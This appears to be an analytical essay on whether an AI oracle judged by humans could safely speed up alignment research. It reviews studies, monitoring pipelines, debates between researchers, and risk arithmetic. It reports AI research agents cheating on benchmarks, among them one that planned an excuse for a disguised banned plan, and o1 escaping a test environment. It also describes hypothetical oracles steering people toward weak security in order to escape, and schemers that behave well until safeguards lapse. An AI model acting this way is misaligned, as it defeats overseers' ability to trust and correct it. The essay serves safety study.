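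The same group then tested the ideas by having researchers carry them out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

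| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, which shows that experts had overrated the AI's ideas much more than the human ones. The AI's ideas ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that they were worse.

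Selection may explain part of this. A system that picks the most promising-looking of thousands of ideas will tend to pick ones that look better than they are. Training the system on these experts' grades, which nobody had done, would probably have made the effect stronger.

Si and colleagues also found that an idea's score as a written proposal was mostly a poor predictor of its score after the project was carried out. Among the AI's ideas, those rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting as completed projects. An oracle trained on the proposal scores would have learned to produce more ideas that experts find exciting, but there would be little reason to expect better research from it.

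The 43 projects needed for the better grades took about 4,400 hours of work, while reviewing one finished project took under an hour. The second grades were still opinions, but the reviewers now had results to judge instead of having to guess. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems. The experts' difficulty in judging untested ideas is less likely to have changed.

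As one remedy, Si and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how an idea will turn out, and using the results of finished experiments to improve later ideas. For ideas that someone can test within a few weeks, this would replace some of the human judgement in the oracle's training with measured results.

### How developers check the work

Chen and colleagues give a detailed account of reviewing at a developer. People do most of their part before the agents start. For every candidate benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers from a model before deciding whether to use it. After that, AI and ordinary software do most of the checking:

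1. An AI monitor reads the code for each proposed method. It rejects the method if the training data include benchmark questions, or come from the agent itself or a larger model.
2. Approval covers only that exact code. If the agent edits anything, it has to ask again.
3. A separate program scores the trained model. The operating system keeps the hidden test data out of the agents' reach.
4. After the run, another monitor searches the full record of the agent's work, including its written reasoning, for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then examines anything suspicious in full.

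This process found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. About two thirds were reruns in the hope of a lucky score. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan, and one agent planned its excuse in its reasoning: "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its alignment failure, and none was among the methods the study reported.

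The true rate is unknown, because the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. If they missed half of the cheating, the true rate would be nearly 5%. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the final examiner, so the examiner may share the researcher's blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The last check works best on agents that write down what they are doing.

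AI checkers are improving quickly at finding known kinds of error. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on public policy studies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By July 2026, the best model found 99% when a paper contained a single error. A checker that good would be very useful for catching a wrong calculation. But the errors came from a catalogue of known types, so the result provides little evidence of how well a checker would catch mistakes that nobody has thought to catalogue, such as a file name that reveals the purpose of a test.

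Outsiders know less about how developers review the work they don't publish. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic estimated that people make a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's safety report on the release, doesn't mention this. Readers therefore can't tell from the report whether people reviewed Sol's work thoroughly.

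### An oracle without a laboratory

Nearly all of these systems were agents. They could try an idea, see it fail and try another, while an oracle would hand in its first guess. That would be a serious loss. While developing their set-up, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and the agents that worked from this pool made much less progress. Many ideas that sounded principled simply didn't work. (This comes from development runs, not a full experiment, but it fits what happened to the ideas that Si and colleagues tested.)

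A developer could run the experiments that the oracle can't. The oracle would write a method, ordinary software would run it, and the developer would include the result in the next question. Each method in the August study was a self-contained program that trained for about half an hour, so 150 of them would need only about 75 hours on one chip, plus time for the tests. The developer would decide how often to run each method and which scores to reveal, so the oracle couldn't rerun a weak method until it scored well by chance, or send the server one changed prediction after another. The oracle could still propose a shortcut, such as always choosing the most common answer, so someone would also have to read each method.

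This works for questions that a quick experiment can answer with a number. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could also run experiments, and did so competently, but they chose weak tests and drew conclusions that their results didn't support. An oracle would leave the engineering, which those agents did well, to the developer. It would mostly decide what is worth testing and what the results mean, which is where those agents failed.

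## Whether the oracle would speed up alignment work safely

Suppose judges can recognise most of an oracle's good answers, including its advice on which experiments to run and what the results mean. Suppose also that the oracle isn't scheming. A developer who wants it to speed up alignment research safely still needs four more things to be true:

1. An oracle good enough to help arrives well before an AI dangerous enough to take control.
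2. It stays an oracle, and nobody turns it into a system that acts on its own.
3. It speeds up work on safety at least as much as work on capability.
4. When a judge approves a wrong answer, people can correct the mistake before it does great harm.

### Useful before dangerous

Yudkowsky expects useful and dangerous abilities to arrive together. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also interprets him as expecting AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to other fields, such as alignment. If so, a developer would get little help from an oracle while it was still safe to ask.

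Christiano thinks AI will improve itself by doing research much as people do, and will get better at this gradually. Well before it can double the pace of AI research, it should be able to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes. By the time it can double the pace, he thinks, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until they were overwhelming, because training favours models that do impressive things. A reviewer of his essay replied that an AI might do its best in fields with plenty of training data and fail on purpose in a field with little, such as alignment.

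So far, events fit Christiano's view better. AI agents have found better training methods for known alignment failures, and no AI has taken control. But the agents worked on problems where their results could be scored, so someone who shares Yudkowsky's view could accept this evidence and still expect that only systems too dangerous to consult could help with the hardest questions.

Carlsmith has an argument that also covers the hardest questions. An AI able to take control of the world would probably also be able to do alignment research as well as the top human experts, since it would eventually need that ability to make sure the AIs it built shared its goals. So for at least some time before any takeover, someone would probably have an AI that could do the research. This seems right, but the argument doesn't establish whether that period would last two years or two weeks.

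The length of that period matters a lot when people have to judge the answers. If a judge needs a week for each report, they can judge about 26 in six months. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay expected gradual progress until AI can do research on its own, then a jump to superintelligence within months, because AI works so much faster than people. On that view, gradual progress so far doesn't suggest that the useful period will be long.

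Geoffrey Irving, who together with Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. He had just left the AI Security Institute to co-found Resolution, a non-profit that aims to automate much of its alignment research. Its founders argue that AI that can match people at everything can match them at alignment research, but "not necessarily before the AIs become misaligned".

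### Staying an oracle

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that only compute answers for people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act on their own. To answer a hard question well, a system has to decide what to look up, what to try and when to stop, and it can learn to make these decisions better if it makes them itself. This fits the poor progress Anthropic's agents made when they worked from ideas written in advance.

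A critic of Gwern's essay replied that the two kinds of system specialise, and argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge fixed body of text, while the part that acts is a small addition. This may be right, but it makes an oracle harder to keep as only an oracle, because anyone who has it can add the small part that acts.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies also have a commercial reason to make their models act on their own, because customers want this. It adds that wanting a docile tool isn't enough to get one, since training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests.

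Gwern's argument has held up well as a forecast of what developers would build. The assistant Leike described in 2022 came close to an oracle, but most of the AI systems that do research in 2026 are agents. A developer can still keep one copy of a model as an oracle, for questions where a person should read the answer before it is acted on, while other copies run experiments as agents. But the developer has to want this and accept that work on those questions will be slower.

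An oracle's advice could also push people towards giving it more freedom. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan a tool could find for many goals would include turning the tool into an agent. The plan might do this as a side effect, or by leading people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. A developer who keeps asking the oracle which experiment to run next, and always runs it, has in effect turned it into a slow agent without writing any new code.

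Such a push could be hard to see in the plan. In an online discussion of oracles, a critic imagined asking one for a plan to cure cancer. The plan needs a database, and two popular ones would work equally well, but one has weaker security. An oracle with even a slight tendency to try to escape could recommend the weaker one every time and give only true reasons. A defender of oracles answered that nobody should run the plan on the oracle's own machine or connect that machine to the internet. The critic replied that people would once have been just as reluctant to connect language models to the internet.

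A developer could give up on a strict oracle and still keep human judges. Carlsmith defines "hand-off" as the point at which people no longer contribute anything to the safety or quality of alignment research, and he argues that AI can do expert research long before that. The research could run without waiting for people, who would assess the results as they came in and step in when they saw a problem. This would remove much of the delay, but flawed work would go ahead whenever nobody noticed the flaw. If the developer had to wait for a judge's approval instead, a judge who was unsure could stop the work by doing nothing.

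### Helping safety more than capability

An oracle that can explain how to make a model honest can probably also explain how to make it better at coding. Christiano expects AI to speed up both alignment and capabilities work, and he therefore rejects arguments that self-improving AI would quickly become lethal. He grants that the alignment problem remains, since AI might not solve it if people can't. Speeding up both kinds of work may not be enough either.

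Speeding up safety and capability research equally is enough only if safety was going to finish first anyway. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is three years away and the research needed to make it safe would take six. If an oracle triples the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in one year and the safety research finishes in two, which is still too late. For safety to finish first in this example, the oracle has to speed it up more than twice as much as capability, or people have to hold capability back.

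There is good reason to fear that the oracle would speed up capability research more than alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capability researchers can usually measure what they want, whereas alignment researchers have to rely on proxies. An AI that learns from measured results should therefore improve faster at capability research. The reviewer of Christiano's essay made the same point against his claim that AI will help with alignment as soon as it can double the pace of AI research.

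Carlsmith finds some comfort in the fact that checking is a problem elsewhere too. If people can't tell good work from bad, that will slow the automation of capability research and many profitable jobs, so companies will spend heavily on solving the problem. But he thinks a solution that is good enough for ordinary business may allow too many mistakes for alignment. And AI may automate capability research well before it automates science in general, in which case better methods of checking could arrive too late.

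Resolution hopes to shift the balance towards safety by automating theory. A proof checker can check a proof immediately, so mathematical work on alignment might speed up more than experiments. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and Irving thinks the big AI companies do hardly any theory. This looks like a sensible use of an oracle. However, the proofs will concern simplified models of AI, and Resolution accepts that even a formal proof would need experimental support.

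Results can also serve both purposes. RLHF, which OpenAI counted as alignment research, also made its models much more useful as products. Resolution plans to publish its results quickly after reviewing them for dual use. This review controls who can read a result but doesn't restrict what its discoverer does with it.

A developer could reserve its oracle for questions about safety, but it would fall behind any competitors that asked theirs about everything, and it may find it hard to keep the rule for long. Competition also affects what developers do with good answers. Irving thinks the training methods that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. If an oracle recommended a method that took five times as much computing, a developer in a close race might well ignore it.

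It is hard to tell how progress in alignment now compares with progress in capabilities. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before relies on tests that many people accept as measures of capability. A similar estimate for alignment would be difficult because researchers don't agree on how to measure alignment progress.

### Catching a mistake in time

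Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky confuses this with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before that try, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can test ideas on small models that show alignment failures, and against standards for understanding a model's internal workings that nobody can yet meet. When an idea fails, they can try again.

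Researchers could correct most of an oracle's wrong answers in this way. If a judge approves a training method that doesn't work, someone trains a small model with it and finds out. But Christiano also grants that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. Nothing would then force them to find the remaining mistakes until it was too late.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways alignment research can fail without sabotage. A developer may look for a way to make its next model safe and not find one, in which case it knows it has failed and can stop. Or it may find something that looks like a solution but isn't, and discover the mistake only after releasing the model.

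The release follows from the overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues define as an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, given all the evidence. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report, or just one person's opinion. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must also include an estimate of the chance that people will be able to judge that agent's research well enough to assess the agent after it.

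Small risks add up over such a series. If a developer moves through five generations of agents and each time accepts a 2% chance that the new one is scheming, the chance that at least one is scheming is nearly 10%, assuming the risks are independent.

### Ten papers and one assumption

A shared assumption distorts the assessment by an amount that depends on how likely the assumption is to be false. Suppose a developer thinks its next model is equally likely to be scheming or safe. The oracle and its judges produce ten papers, each reporting a different test of the model. A safe model always gets a favourable result and a scheming model gets one a third of the time, so a favourable paper is three times as likely if the model is safe.

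All ten come out favourable. If they are independent, the probability that the model is scheming is

$$\frac{(1/3)^{10}}{1+(1/3)^{10}} = \frac{1}{59{,}050}.$$

Most developers would probably accept a risk of 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on the same theory of how models behave, that the theory has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every paper comes out favourable whether or not the model is scheming. A scheming model can now get ten favourable papers in two ways. It can be lucky ten times when the theory is true, or the theory can be false. The probability that the model is scheming becomes

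$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8\,(1/3)^{10}}{1 + 0.2 + 0.8\,(1/3)^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{6}.$$

The risk is nearly 10,000 times higher, although no paper contains an error that a judge could find by reading it.

We can get the same answer by first updating the probability that the theory is false. Ten favourable papers are certain if the theory is false but not if it is true, so they raise that probability from 20% to one in three. If the theory is false, the papers provide no evidence about scheming, and its probability is still one half. The probability of scheming is therefore half of one third, or one in six.

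After the first few, more papers of the same kind hardly reduce the risk. The first three would bring it down from 50% to about 19%, the next seven would bring it to 17%, and a thousand more would leave it there. One further favourable paper that didn't depend on the theory would cut the risk to about 6%. If researchers tested the theory itself and reduced the doubt about it from 20% to 2%, the risk would fall to about 2%. So an oracle that can write a hundred papers in a week isn't much use for reducing the risk unless some of those papers are independent of the theory.

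The difficulty in practice is that nobody hands the developer the 20%. Bowkis and colleagues list three places where papers can pick up shared errors:

- The AI agents that write them have the same training and often the same weights.
- The human judges have similar biases.
- The research itself reuses the same assumptions and methods.

Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same tool for reading a model's internal activity, but others are not. A group of papers can even depend on one another when no two of them do. Similarly, if two coins are tossed, neither result alone reveals whether they match, but the two together do. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that relied on this being impossible would fail at the same time.

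Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from safety cases, where engineers sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. This should help with the dependencies that somebody has noticed. They also consider basing the assessment on a few key papers. That would be simpler, but the assessment would then depend on whoever picks the papers, and that might be an AI.

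Another of their ideas is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a handful of new studies that people have time to check properly. The agent would score well if a second AI could predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone. This would save judges a lot of reading. But because the score depends on agreement with the original conclusions, the agent would be rewarded for preserving a mistake that runs through all the research.

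A developer can still leave room for correction by releasing a model to a few people first, watching it closely and keeping the ability to shut it down. These precautions work well if the model makes honest mistakes or is too weak to resist. They work much less well against a capable schemer, which is what the assessment was supposed to rule out, because it could behave well until the precautions no longer mattered.

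### Starting with the checkable work

Carlsmith proposes first using AI to do an enormous amount of research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Much of it would test the methods people need for research that can't be checked this way, such as debate and tools for detecting scheming. Automated researchers could also test the theories that many other papers rely on. In the example above, testing those theories was far more valuable than producing additional papers.

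This seems the most natural way to use a human-judged oracle, and Anthropic's experiments in 2026 are a modest start. The last step, from questions with measurable answers to questions without them, is still the uncertain one.

Carlsmith gives the plan "a real shot" and lists many ways it could fail. Some are mundane, such as a company obtaining AI that can do expert alignment research and then giving it too little computing power, staff or time. He also warns that the plan could make people complacent or distract them from slowing down. Even if the plan never yields AI that can do expert alignment research, he thinks it can still produce evidence of how dangerous the situation is, which might persuade people to act.

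### Learning more before asking

Wentworth thinks the main obstacle to the plan is the ignorance of the people who would give the orders. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, he considers whether better software could make up for it. He tells a story, which may be partly legend, about a military aircraft with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake. Attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem.

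An oracle's screen could show similar reminders, such as a line above every answer saying that the text may have nothing to do with reality. Wentworth expects these to help, but only against mistakes the designer already knows about, just as somebody had to notice that pilots were confusing the levers. The designer would need to be an expert on alignment, or work closely with one, which brings back the original problem.

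So he still wants people to learn more about alignment themselves, in particular how to align systems much smarter than people, rather than tricks that work on current models but will probably fail later. He admits that nobody will learn this very well, because there are no such systems to practise on. But he thinks a little progress on the main obstacle is worth more than a lot of progress elsewhere.

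The usual reply, which Leike also made, is that people would have to recognise a solution even if other people had found it. The reviewer of Wentworth's essay added that open debate wouldn't work at all if people couldn't recognise solutions, and didn't believe we live in such a world.

The reply shows that alignment research needs good judges even without AI, but not that the need is equally pressing in both cases. Human researchers produce work slowly, and colleagues have years to find fault with it, often while trying to build on it. An oracle might deliver a decade's worth of research in a month, so judges who are good enough for the human work might not be good enough for the oracle's.

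Wentworth's advice is also compatible with Carlsmith's. Alignment researchers who work with an oracle on checkable questions will presumably learn something about alignment. The only conflict is that both take time, and a developer that expects superintelligence within two or three years has little time for education.

### Waiting

Irving would rather have more time. He has said that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet, and that "the world should try hard to realise that plan", according to a British legislator's opinion article in PoliticsHome. When 80,000 Hours asked him when the right moment to slow down would be, he answered "Now" and added that a careful analysis would probably put it some way in the past.

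His reason is that present methods may stop working once AI passes human ability. A Go program that trains only against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent but becomes a bad player, and it loses heavily to a strong one. Irving, a decent amateur, finds that his game gets worse after too many matches with weaker players. An oracle that trains for long enough on the approval of the same judges has much the same problem as the Go program.

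Irving also doesn't trust good behaviour to carry over to new tasks by itself. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without writing anything racist. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it stayed polite on factual questions but would readily write appalling racist poems. One could fairly object that today's models are far better at applying a rule in a new setting. Irving accepts that they may be improving, but doesn't think anyone should rely on this as much as the AI companies do. He thinks the companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

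He describes several forms a slowdown could take. A company could pause for a few months just before training a particularly dangerous model, and move people and computing power from capability to safety. This would also let it use alignment methods that are two to ten times slower. A treaty between several countries could slow things down for longer. He doesn't think either would stop progress completely. He argues that the economy would keep benefiting for years even if nobody trained a new model, because companies have barely begun to use the existing ones.

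Getting everyone to agree to slow down would be hard. Irving thinks fewer than ten people could decide it, counting the heads of the AI companies and a few national leaders, but those people compete with one another and would each want proof that the others had slowed down too. He says the measures couldn't be perfectly fair and would need monitoring and inspections.

Others have made similar proposals. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a July report that recommends an international deal, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that the step to superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A, a proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He thinks people can probably solve alignment, but not in three months, so Plan A would let a pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. When asked what he expects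 to happen, he says people won't solve it in time.

A long pause would also allow research by people who are smarter than anyone is now. Yudkowsky wants humanity to stop advancing AI until it has enhanced human intelligence, because he doesn't think experiments on weak AI will show how to handle strong AI. Carlsmith discusses whole brain emulation, a fast form of enhancement in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a human brain. An emulated researcher might have human values from the start, which an AI might not. Carlsmith supports careful work on emulation but thinks it unwise to count on it, because it could take longer than developers are willing to wait.

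Irving isn't counting on a slowdown either, and Resolution is in effect his backup in case there isn't one. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, much of it to pay for AI research. Its founders say they aren't confident that automated alignment research will work in time, even with AI that isn't scheming. They may find only obstacles, in which case "we might need to yell", and this is partly why they chose not to join an AI company.

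A slowdown would make several of the plan's premises easier to satisfy. Judges could assess more than 26 reports, developers could use slower methods, and safety research could catch up without having to outpace capabilities research. But someone would still have to decide when to end the delay and build superintelligence, and that decision would require another overall safety assessment. Extra years would let researchers replace ten papers that share an assumption with ten that don't, but they would still have to judge whether the new papers shared some other assumption.
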